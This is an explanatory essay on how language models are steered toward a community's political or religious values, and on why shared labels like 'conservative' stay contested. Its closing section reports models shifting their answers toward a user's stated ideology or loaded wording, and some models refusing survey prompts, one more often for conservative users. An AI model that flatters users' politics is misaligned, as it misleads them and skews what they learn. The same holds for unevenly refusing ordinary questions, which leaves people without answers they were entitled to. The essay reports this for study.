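# Steering language models toward a community's values, and the dispute over what shared political and religious labels mean

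## How a language model is steered toward one community's values

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots run on such models. People ask them about politics, religion and family life. Governments, churches, political groups and online communities have begun to adapt models so that the answers fit their own values. Steering means any deliberate change that moves a model's answers toward a chosen set of values. It can range from changing a word in a prompt to a new round of training, and a government can also bring it about through a rule that developers must follow.

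Much of this steering uses a label, a word such as "conservative", "feminist", "Christian" or "neutral" that many people claim. Suppose a company has told its chatbot to answer as a conservative, and someone asks whether a mother of small children should work full time. The chatbot could reply that small children need their mother at home. It could reply that the family must decide, and that the government should stop favouring one arrangement through taxes and subsidies. Or it could reply that she should take the job, because a household ought to support itself if it can. Any of these replies could fairly be called conservative, because people who call themselves conservative defend traditional family roles, limited government and self-reliance, and these ideals can lead to different answers here. The replies reflect different content for the label, meaning the positions that a person, group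 or model attaches to it. Political theorists have long argued over why such words stay in dispute.

Anyone who wants a model to favor one of these answers has to intervene at some point in building or using it. The options differ greatly in cost and in how much of the model's behavior they affect.

### From web text to an answer

A developer first pretrains the model on an enormous collection of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text well. The resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. According to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, most developers draw on a crawl of the open web that overlaps with Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots. The archive leans toward English and toward wikis, news sites and blogs. Developers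 then filter the text for quality, and filters that treat Wikipedia as the standard of good writing tend to keep text from wealthy, educated, urban places.

Political views enter a model during pretraining, before anyone tries to steer it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open models and sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned either way, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The researchers also compared the documents' stance on eight policy issues with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation was 0.88, and the base models mostly leaned the same way as the finished ones.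 The correlation is strong but covers few issues, and it does not establish that changing the text would change the answers in proportion.

Steering a model through pretraining requires a full training run. For Olmo 3, one of the three models, the main pretraining collection was 4.05 terabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the instruction set its developers used afterwards. A government can pay for such a run or pressure a company that does. A church or an online forum usually cannot, although volunteers have trained a model at scale once, when more than 1,000 researchers worked together to build BLOOM, a multilingual model, and documented their decisions publicly.

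A cheaper method is to change what the crawl collects or what the filter lets through. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its data. They reasoned partly that Russian law punishes dissent on some subjects, such as LGBT rights, so Russian web text on those subjects mostly repeats the state's view. States can also push in the opposite direction without touching a model. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments that control the media already do this through the text those media leave on the web. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. A cross-national audit, which the paper presents as correlational, found answers more favourable to governments in the languages of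 countries with less media freedom.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. In preference training, a judge chooses between two responses to the same request, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen one and less likely to produce responses like the rejected one. There are often few judges. Peking University hired 28 annotators for one widely used preference set, Ziems and colleagues report. Another set, OpenAssistant, drew on more than 13,000 volunteers, but 89% of them were men and their median age was 26. Some developers replace most human judgments by having a model grade its own responses against a written list of principles, which moves the choice of values from the annotators to whoever writes the principles.

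Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested how much each step matters by stopping the training of small Llama and Qwen models at intervals and asking each version 550 value-laden questions. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and by a large amount. Its effect on one Llama base model's answers about immigration depended on the data set, though neither of the two compared was built to teach a view on the subject. Training on real conversations between people and an older ChatGPT model raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of the training. Training on a synthetic set of task instructions instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

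Preference training changed the answers less. With a standard data set, the probability of a supportive answer rose by between 0.01 and 0.27, depending on the topic and the algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems to understate the largest ones. Their explanation is still persuasive. The preferred and rejected responses in standard data usually take the same stance, so the model can't learn about stances by comparing them. When the researchers built pairs that did differ in values, preference training reshaped the answers. A community that wants to steer a model through preference training therefore needs judges who compare responses that take different stances.

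These results are in slight tension with the finding that base models already lean the same way as finished ones. Pretraining may largely set the direction of the lean, while fine-tuning sets how openly and strongly the model expresses it, which would fit both findings. The evidence is limited because Ceron and colleagues could follow only Olmo 3 through every stage of training, and Bhatia and colleagues left out pretraining.

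Fine-tuning an existing model is the deepest change that a political group or an online community with some money and some programmers can make. The group needs examples that its members have written or approved, and either a model with open weights or a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service. Computing time is a modest obstacle. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) estimate that repeating all their experiments, on two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. When asked to predict the most common survey answer of a given American group, a Llama model was right 53.5% of the time with a prompt alone, 67.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 72.3% after reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for each correct answer.

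Online communities may have particular reason to train a model rather than prompt one, because much of what they value is unwritten. In *VASTU* (2026), small fine-tuned models outperformed prompted models about a hundred times their size at recognising the comments a community values. The fine-tuned models still did poorly, scoring 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

Governments can influence post-training through law. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes how China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, and the companies have to work out how. A government can also buy only models that meet its terms. Even without such demands, a developer's home region influences its models through the training text, the languages they support and local moderation rules. *Large language models reflect the ideology of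 their creators* acknowledges that outsiders can hardly tell these influences apart.

A finished model can be steered without retraining by changing its internal activity. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) used this method to steer models toward Chinese social values. The researchers collected pairs of choices, one in line with a value and one against it, and measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two. They then pushed the activity toward the value as the model wrote. This method doesn't need the large preference data set that fine-tuning would, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a group that rents a model from a company seldom has.

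A community can steer a language model with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before the user writes anything. A church that builds an app on a company's model can write the prompt in an afternoon and change it the next day. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, showed that a prompt naming the desired values could make them more present in a model's responses without changing the model. In tests on a small Llama model, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found no significant overall difference between an instruction to emphasise a single value and a method that alters the model's internal activity. However, how strongly the instruction worked depended on its wording. A prompt can also draw only on what the model learned in training, and Ziems and colleagues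 warn that this is little if the training text hardly contains a community's outlook or contains it mainly as a stereotype.

Retrieval supplies some of what is missing. The operator assembles a library, software searches it for passages relevant to the user's question, and the model receives those passages along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. This suits a church with a catechism or a party with a platform. The operator must choose and maintain the texts, and often needs permission to use them. The answers depend a good deal on which texts are chosen. The "conservative" chatbot would probably answer the question about the mother differently if its library held sermons on family duty rather than free-market economics. There is also no guarantee that a model will use the passages it receives.

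The user's own message comes last. Anyone can write a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, for example "answer as a conservative would". This is free and needs no permission, but the meaning of "conservative" then depends almost entirely on whatever the model learned to associate with the word in earlier stages.

### Three aims for a model that serves people who disagree

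Steering a model toward one community's values is only one way to deal with disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims that researchers had tended to group together as "pluralism".

Overton pluralism requires a model to give all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If asked whether a mother of small children should work, the model would present the case for staying at home, the case for working full time and the serious positions in between. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they draw the boundary badly, the model will give fringe views the same standing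 as well-supported ones.

Steerable pluralism is the aim that one model can faithfully take on any of many perspectives when asked. In the formal definition, the model receives a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and its response must be consistent with that attribute or follow from it. For example, if the question is whether a mother should take a job, the model would argue that she should stay at home when told to answer from a belief in traditional family roles, and that she should take the job when told to answer from a belief in self-reliance. Sorensen and colleagues point out that someone must choose which attributes to allow, and that a broad attribute risks caricature, portraying a group as more uniform or more extreme than its members are.

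Under distributional pluralism, the model should give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of a country's adults think the mother should work part time, the model gives that answer in about 70% of its responses. This is useful to a researcher simulating a survey but rather odd for someone who wants advice. It also requires a target population, and a general chatbot with users everywhere has no obvious one. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that ordinary post-training makes models worse at this matching.

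A church that retrains a model until it can express only the church's teaching has steered the model but has not made it steerably pluralistic, because nobody can steer it toward other values anymore. The church may want that restriction, but a company that sells one model to churches, political parties and ministries has good reason to want a model that each customer can steer.

### Hitting a target and choosing it

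It is easy to confuse whether a steered model moved toward its target with whether the target is the right version of the label.

A model told to answer as a conservative will nearly always answer differently from before, but that doesn't show that it answers as conservatives do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) summarise this objection as "Movement Is Not Fidelity" in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. The word "conservative" may trigger an exaggerated association that moves the model past the people it was supposed to resemble. To detect this, a tester needs a reference group (the real people, text or authority against which to compare the model's version of the label) and some measure of the distance between the two. Matching answers may not be enough either. In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that apply organisations' decision policies, models that differed widely in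 how far they followed the intended policy reached similar accuracy in one domain. Similarly, two "conservative" chatbots could agree that the family should decide about the mother's job, one out of distrust of the state and the other out of respect for the father's authority, and then disagree on the next question.

Researchers have to choose a target before they can test a model, so the choice often goes unnoticed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model answering as a "Liberal" is asked whether the government should give people in need more assistance, less, or about the same as now, and it picks "more". The test counts an answer as correct if it was the one most commonly chosen by that group in a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. A liberal who thinks the current amount is about right would therefore give an answer that the test marks wrong.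 This is a defensible way to build a test, but it involves a decision about what "liberal" means, and no accuracy score can show whether that decision was a good one.

Matching the full spread of answers instead of the most common one doesn't help much either. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case of two equally large groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall average of 50%. If the groups are wings of the same movement, the model matches the movement as a whole but misrepresents both wings.

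Better training cannot fix this kind of mistake, because the training target comes from the data somebody supplies. In the mother's case, a survey of self-described conservatives might give one target, a party's platform another, and the teaching of a conservative church a third. A developer could match any of them exactly, and people could still object that real conservatives think something else.

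## Why people who share a political or religious label disagree about its meaning

People complained that others with the same label were not "real" conservatives, feminists or Christians long before chatbots existed. These arguments rarely end, and philosophers and political scientists have offered several explanations.

### The schools within each label

In the United States, at least three groups call themselves conservative and want different things from government. Traditionalists such as Russell Kirk, who wrote *The Conservative Mind* (1953), value religion, custom and family authority, and distrust planned social change. Libertarians put individual freedom first and want a small state that mostly leaves private morality alone. Populists side with ordinary people against elites, and many of them favour tariffs, public pensions that libertarians would cut, and tight limits on immigration.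 If asked whether a mother of small children should work full time, a populist might say that the government should pay families enough to live on one wage, while a libertarian would object to the subsidy. People also disagree about who counts as a conservative. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom many American conservatives admire, titled a 1960 essay "Why I Am Not a Conservative".

Feminists agree that societies have treated women unjustly, but they differ over the cause and the remedy. Liberal feminists seek equal rights and opportunities within existing institutions, for example through equal-pay laws. Radical feminists see male dominance as a system that reaches into sexuality and family life, so they think opening more jobs to women would leave most of it in place. Socialist feminists connect women's position to capitalism, which relies on unpaid housework and child care. Religious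 feminists argue from scripture. The Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, for example, reads the Qur'an as supporting women's equality.

Feminists within the same school also disagree about sex and gender. Trans-inclusive feminists count trans women as women, while gender-critical feminists hold that sex is biological and fixed, and that some of women's rights and spaces should depend on it. Catharine MacKinnon and Sheila Jeffreys are both prominent radical feminists, but MacKinnon is trans-inclusive and Jeffreys is gender-critical.

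Churches disagree about who counts as a Christian. Most, including the Catholic, Orthodox and large Protestant churches, profess the Trinity, the doctrine that one God exists as Father, Son and Holy Spirit. Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses call themselves Christians but reject that doctrine as the other churches state it. In 2001 the Vatican ruled that Latter-day Saint baptism is not valid, so a Latter-day Saint who becomes Catholic must be baptized again, while a Lutheran normally need not be. Many evangelicals reserve the word "Christian" for people who have personally turned to Christ, which can exclude lifelong churchgoers.

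### Shared concepts in different arrangements

In *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996), the political theorist Michael Freeden explains how such schools can differ so much and still be related. He treats an ideology as an arrangement of political concepts such as liberty, equality and authority. Most ideologies contain most of these concepts, but in different positions. Some concepts form an ideology's core, adjacent concepts make the core more definite, and peripheral ones connect it to particular policies and events.

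The arrangement matters because each concept has several possible meanings, and the concepts around it narrow them down. Liberty tends to mean freedom from taxes and regulation when it is placed beside private property, but beside equality it may mean having the money and education to do what one chooses. Freeden calls settling on one meaning "decontestation". In the case of the working mother, a libertarian and a traditionalist can both appeal to the family, but the libertarian means a private household that the state should leave alone, while the traditionalist means an institution with its own roles and duties.

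Freeden finds that conservatives share only a few core ideas. They prefer change that seems natural and gradual, and they believe that the social order rests on something beyond human control, such as God, nature or history. They develop many of their other positions in reaction to whichever opponent they face. This would help explain why some conservatives defended free markets against socialists and others now defend tariffs against supporters of global trade. His account fits less well with libertarians who would abolish long-standing institutions overnight.

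### Gallie's seven conditions

Freeden's account does not explain why the schools keep fighting over one word instead of taking separate names. Decades earlier, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie had proposed an answer in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He argued that using some concepts properly involves endless dispute about their proper use.

He illustrated this with an imaginary sport that resembles skittles. Every team bowls, but one concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin. The sport has no points and no official judges. "The champions" are whichever team plays the game best, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does. A concept of this kind meets seven conditions:

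1. It is appraisive, meaning that it credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.
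6. All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar, which can be a person, a group or a tradition.
7. It is plausible that competition between the sides sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

Gallie added two conditions, the exemplar and the benefits of competition, to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones, in which people unknowingly use one word for two different things.

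Gallie thought that belonging to a religion best fitted his conditions for an essentially contested concept, and his example was "a Christian life". Christians value such a life and look back to the same exemplar, but they rank charity, worship and doctrine differently within it. Gallie was less certain that Christians must use the phrase against one another, but he concluded that after so much history the contest is now part of the religion. He expected liberal Christians to accept that competition does some good, though a church that regards its rivals as heretics would be unlikely to agree. Living a Christian life also differs from counting as a Christian. A church can rule on whether someone's baptism is valid, whereas the sport in Gallie's analogy has no judges, but churches dispute whose rulings count.

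"Feminist" meets most of the conditions. People who call themselves feminists use the word as praise, although others use it as an insult, and feminists' goals have changed greatly since the campaigns for the vote. But feminists have no founder whom they all accept. Gallie found the same problem with democracy, and accepted a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality as its exemplar. He thought such a tradition could serve even if it was vague. The history of campaigns for women's rights could be the exemplar for feminists. Both Feminists for Life, an American group that opposes abortion, and feminists who defend abortion rights claim the suffrage leader Susan B. Anthony as a forerunner.

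"Conservative" fits Gallie's theory worst. Many people use the word to describe a political position without praising it. Conservatives in different countries also lack an obvious common exemplar, since British conservatives may look to Edmund Burke and American ones to the founders who broke with the British Crown. The theory fits better within one country, where traditionalists and libertarians can admire the same founders for different reasons. Gallie admitted that none of his examples met his conditions perfectly. Still, his theory gives only weak grounds for saying that conservatives everywhere are arguing over one concept.

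### Arguing about how to use a word

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson looked instead at how people try to win such arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he described the "persuasive definition" in a 1938 essay. Stevenson held that a word can have both a descriptive meaning and an emotional force. Someone who gives a persuasive definition changes the word's descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force, so that listeners transfer their approval to something new.

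CNRS's *Definition (4)*, an entry from a French research organisation, retells Charles Stevenson's example of two people discussing a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because there are gaps in his education and literary knowledge. The other says his imagination, sensitivity and originality give him deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker has kept the admiration that goes with "culture" and attached it to different qualities. People do the same when they say that "true feminism" means protecting motherhood, or that it means abolishing the family.

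Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, developed a related idea without relying on Stevenson's theory of emotional meaning. In a "metalinguistic negotiation", people disagree about how a word should be used, but they express the disagreement by using the word and seldom mention the word itself. For example, two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes but are negotiating what will count as spicy, which affects whether they add more spice.

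Another example is a sports radio debate over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew the horse's speed and record. One side consistently applied "athlete" to animals and the other never did, which is evidence that they meant different things by it. Each side therefore said something true in its own sense of the word. But by using the word that way, each side also recommended its own sense, and these recommendations conflicted. The choice of sense mattered because people give athletes a certain kind of esteem.

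The same analysis applies to the claim that "no real Christian would support that policy". Two people may disagree about this claim even if both know exactly what the policy does and what each church teaches. They are arguing about which people and policies should benefit from the respect other Christians have for the word "Christian".

Some philosophers doubt that the analysis captures what is central to disputes about values. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This limit on the theory seems right. Two people can negotiate whether Missouri is in the Midwest with very little at stake, and two parents can disagree about a mother's job without disputing what any word means.

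### Are the disputes merely verbal?

A sceptic could say these disputes look pointless, because if traditionalists and libertarians mean different things by "conservative", they could call themselves "conservative-1" and "conservative-2" and stop arguing. Philosophers similarly test a disagreement by asking whether it remains when both sides restate their views without the disputed word.

Many of these disagreements survive when people stop using the label. Two feminists who never say "feminist" can still disagree about whether the law should permit abortion. People can also keep disagreeing about the word itself, because it matters who gets to use it. Plunkett and Sundell give the example of "torture", which the United Nations defined broadly and the American Justice Department once defined very narrowly. The choice of definition affects how a government treats prisoners. Plunkett and Sundell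 add that people addressing the public have good reason to refuse a neutral paraphrase, since their listeners already have attitudes to the familiar word. A church that agreed to call itself "Christian-2" would give up a name it cares about.

Gallie answers the sceptic by saying that the rivals share a concept, because they all try to carry on the achievement of one exemplar. Plunkett and Sundell's reply doesn't require a shared concept, since they hold that people can genuinely disagree while meaning different things. Their reply is therefore stronger for "conservative", where it is doubtful that the rivals share an exemplar.

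Another objection is that a word has a correct meaning, which people can discover. In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill argued that the meaning of a term already in use is "an unknown quantity to be sought" and not something that anyone may fix at will. Some uses are indeed wrong, such as applying "conservative" to every supporter of violent revolution. But Mill's own example of "gentleman" shows that people who look for a word's meaning can find more than one. The word originally meant a man born into a certain rank, and gradually came to stand for qualities that people associated with men of that rank. A man born outside that rank who had excellent manners would be a gentleman only in the later sense.

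An accurate report of how people use a word doesn't settle how they should use it. Hitchcock's *Definition* distinguishes reporting a meaning from stipulating one and from advocating one. People who advocate a meaning can still have better or worse reasons for it. Plunkett and Sundell point out that a biologist's definition of "fruit", which includes tomatoes, suits a biology lesson better than a cook's definition does. Gallie similarly argued that a good argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert, and can rationally persuade someone who was already wavering. Neither point implies that everyone will eventually agree.

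### What people who call themselves conservative believe

Political scientists have found that the label "conservative" predicts people's views less well than one might expect. They distinguish symbolic ideology, the label a person chooses, from operational ideology, the person's positions on what government should do. A survey of conservatives may therefore not settle what the label means, even if its meaning lies in how people use it.

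In the United States, people's political labels often conflict with their policy views. Ellis and Stimson (2012), in *Conflicted Conservatism*, found that roughly one in three self-identified conservatives held liberal views on both economic and cultural matters. These "conflicted conservatives" nearly always outnumbered the "constrained" conservatives, who held conservative views on both. The public as a whole shows a similar pattern, with Americans calling themselves conservative more often than liberal for decades. Yet across the 7,000 survey questions Ellis and Stimson collected about whether government should do more, less or the same, liberal answers were more common in nearly every year from 1956 onwards, according to Political Wire's *Many Conservatives Are Actually Liberals* (2014).

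Truthout's *America Not as Politically Conservative as You Think* reports a finer breakdown from an earlier working paper by the same researchers. Only 26% of self-identified conservatives were constrained conservatives, and another 34% were "moral conservatives", who thought of themselves as conservative because of their personal values. Ellis and Stimson's chapter *Conservatism as Social and Religious Identity* traces much of the label's appeal to sources that have little to do with politics. A person who attends church and raises children strictly may feel conservative and still want the government to spend more on schools.

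In *Ideological Labels in America*, Claassen, Tucker and Smith (2015) compared people's positions on 14 issues with the ideological labels the same people gave those positions. They found conflicted conservatism among more than 30% of Americans, most often on education and welfare spending. This figure is close to Ellis and Stimson's one in three, but it is a share of all Americans, while theirs is a share of self-identified conservatives.

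Some of the mismatch may come from people not knowing the terms. Kalmoe (2020), drawing on research that goes back to a 1964 essay by the political scientist Philip Converse, reports that only about a fifth of the public understands liberal and conservative terminology. Ellis and Stimson argue that ignorance alone would produce similar numbers of self-described conservatives with liberal views and self-described liberals with conservative views, whereas the second group barely exists. Their argument is not quite right, because if most people hold liberal positions, choosing labels at random would make the first group larger. But random choice would still not make the second group so rare, so something must draw people to the label "conservative" in particular.

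Ellis and Stimson write of "mistaken application" of the terms by conflicted conservatives. That judgement depends on treating policy positions as the test of the word. Someone who uses "conservative" for a way of living can support a larger school budget without misdescribing that life.

### Four things that a label can name

A person who asks what conservatives, feminists or Christians think could be asking about any of four things:

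- **The average view of those who claim the label.** A survey can measure this, but it gives as much weight to someone who rarely thinks about politics as to a lifelong activist. For American conservatives, it could produce a more generous spending policy than most conservative politicians would accept.
- **A founding text.** Christians have the Bible, although they disagree about how to read it. Feminists can look to Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) and conservatives to Burke, but few people in either group feel bound by these texts.
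- **The ruling of an authority.** The Catholic Church has offices that settle questions of doctrine for Catholics. Feminists have no such office. A party platform comes closest for conservatives, and many of them reject parts of it.
- **Outsiders' image of the group.** People who don't belong to a group also have beliefs about it, which can be accurate, out of date or hostile. Much of what the public reads about a group comes from such people.

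People can define a label such as "Catholic" by scripture, official teaching, members' views or outsiders' impressions, and these can lead to different answers to the same question. The Bible doesn't discuss modern contraceptives. Pope Paul VI condemned artificial contraception in 1968, and the Catholic Church still teaches that it is wrong, but most American Catholics tell pollsters that it is morally acceptable. An outsider may imagine that Catholics have large families because they obey the pope.

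## What happens when a label is put in the prompt

"Answer as a conservative" is a persona prompt, which leaves the model to fill in what the label means. "I am a conservative" describes the user, who may want advice that suits a conservative or the same answer anyone else would get. A prompt can also omit the label and list positions, such as that the state should not favour one family arrangement over another, in which case whoever writes the list decides what the label means. Researchers have tested all three kinds of prompt, mostly by asking models political questions and measuring how far the answers shift.

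### A label added to a persona

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, short descriptions of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a historian from Ankara. They told the models to take the Political Compass Test as each person. The test asks whether you agree or disagree with 62 statements, then scores the answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. Most personas scored as left-libertarian. The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and repeated the test.

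The table gives the average shift in points. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarian answers.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
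| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-wing label moved every model in the intended direction, and it moved the large models a long way. The left-wing label had a smaller effect on the large models, probably in large part because personas that already give left-wing answers have less room to move left.

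Oddly, three of the four small models moved to the economic right when told to be left-libertarian. Qwen 2.5 7B moved further right under that label than under "right-authoritarian". Bernardelle and colleagues don't establish why. The small models may have responded to the usual American sense of "libertarian", which implies free markets, whereas on the Political Compass the word only means the opposite of authoritarian.

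These labels are deliberately extreme, and few people would describe themselves as "right-authoritarian". The weaker effects are also hard to distinguish from the effects of wording. When the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, Mistral's average moved by 1.51 points on the social axis, more than the left-libertarian label moved it. Even without a political label, personas connected with history tended to answer from the economic left, and those connected with business from the right. An operator who tells a chatbot to speak as a small-business owner may therefore be steering it politically without intending to.

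### Positions instead of a name

*Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of political labels with stances associated with them, based on gendered words. Nine models completed sentences in which a named person was, for example, a congressperson, congressman or congresswoman. Some prompts told the model to sound "progressive" or "conservative". Others replaced the label with an associated stance, such as using inclusive language or following traditional values. The score was the gender-neutral word's share of the total probability the model gave to all the variants. A model that gave "congressperson" a 2% probability, "congressman" 5% and "congresswoman" 1% would score 25%.

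All nine models used more neutral job titles when prompted with a progressive label or stance than with the conservative equivalent. But the progressive stances generally produced more neutral wording than the word "progressive" did, and this changed the study's main result. Watson and colleagues wanted to know whose language a model produces when asked for "correct" or "natural" English. For job titles, the answer was mixed when they used the labels for comparison, but when they used the stances, "correct" English was closer to the conservative side in almost every case.

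A request for inclusive language unsurprisingly produces inclusive language. The label "progressive" is also associated with views on taxes, policing and much else, so it is less closely tied to any single word choice. The study covered one narrow subject, and the researchers chose the stances partly by intuition.

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) later extended the comparison to politics more broadly and to newer models. In *Political Plasticity*, they asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. They first put only a label in the system prompt, with instructions such as "Answer based on a left ideology". Next they kept that instruction and added the left's or the right's position on nine topics, including abortion, guns, immigration and health care. Finally, they put the content in the user's message instead, as four questions on those topics with left-wing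 or right-wing answers already supplied.

The label alone changed few answers in most models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and not always in a consistent direction. To the researchers' surprise, adding the nine positions hardly helped. The answered examples worked much better, mainly on economic questions, and the shift grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine. Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were exceptions and adapted to all three kinds of prompt.

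The successful version moved the material from the system prompt to the user's message and turned the statements into answered questions. Either change could explain the result. The result doesn't show that content works better than a label, because the list of positions was also content.

Some of the shift in answers also had little to do with politics. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, most models shifted opposite to the expected direction. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models kept their earlier pattern. In a final test that mixed original and reversed questions, GPT-5 mini and nano adapted in all six languages tested, while Llama 3.3 70B barely moved in English.

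That last result seems to clash with the table above, where the same Llama model moved by more than five points on each axis. The final test used examples and no identity label, so the model may respond more strongly to a named identity than to examples. The questions also differed. One sample question that Bianchi and colleagues used as a pattern for their set was whether all voluntary sports should be legal, however violent, and the label "right" gives little guidance on that.

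People can still dispute what a label means after its positions are listed. *Political Plasticity* lists a preference for private health care over a government system as a position of the "right", and a populist conservative who wants public health insurance would not share it. But because the position is written down, he can object to it, which he can't do with whatever the model associates with the word "right".

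Another way to spell out a label is to list the group's values. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) used a small part of an American opinion survey to build value profiles for 22 groups, then had models predict each group's most common answers to the survey's questions. Compared with a prompt that only named the group, the profiles raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points in three models. For religious groups, the accuracy of one of these models, Microsoft's Phi-4, rose from 44.5% to 57.4%. For groups defined by political ideology, the profiles made almost no difference, with changes of +0.2, +0.8 and −1.1 points. Perhaps the name of a political camp already gives a model most of the information in a short value profile.

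### "I am a conservative"

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust their answers when a user mentions her politics but doesn't ask the model to share them. They wrote 2,700 short user biographies that varied political ideology, race, gender, age and education. They placed each one before survey questions whose wording stayed the same, covering up to ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and scored the answers on a five-point scale.

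Every model that could be analysed shifted its answers towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 1.48 points for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, 1.47 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.83 for Command A, both also open-weight. Two closed models had smaller gaps, 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, so the models were mostly responding to the stated ideology rather than inferring users' politics from their backgrounds.

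Some models often declined to answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the biography prompts on the first attempt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of them even after retries, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. The researchers left Gemini out of this comparison.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user, can affect even tests that mention no user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an experiment that asked six leading models the same political questions and varied only the identity of the person asking. According to the paper, an ordinary bias test may partly measure how a model responds to the kind of person it takes the tester to be, in which case the model's "default" politics depends partly on who seems to be asking.

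Users also reveal their politics through vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers of all ten models moved towards the side whose term the question used. On multiple-choice questions, the shift ranged from 0.51 to 1.55 points among the seven open-weight models and from 0.16 to 1.01 among the three closed ones.

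Changing the term reversed which side of the issue a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. The closed models differed widely. GPT-6 Luna reversed itself in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Reversals were rarer when the models wrote free text. The rate for the open-weight models was then 9.8%, but it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model graded the answers.

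In the open-weight models, loaded premises had a larger average effect than contested terms (1.22 points against 0.88). For example, a question about immigration might begin with pressure on public services or with economic growth. In free text, their effect ranged from 1.02 points for Qwen 3.6 27B to 2.21 for Mistral Large. On multiple-choice questions, Command A's effect was only 0.37 points and was not significant under a stricter statistical test.

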